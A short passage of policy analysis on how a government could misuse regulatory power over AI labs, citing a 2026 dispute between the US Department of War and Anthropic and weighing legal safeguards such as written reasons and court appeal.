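A government can also use its power over a lab for purposes other than safety. In early 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An official with a general power to block models could threaten to use it in a similar dispute. A law can reduce that danger by limiting the regulator to stated risks, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. However, each protection would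 also help an overconfident company resist a justified order.
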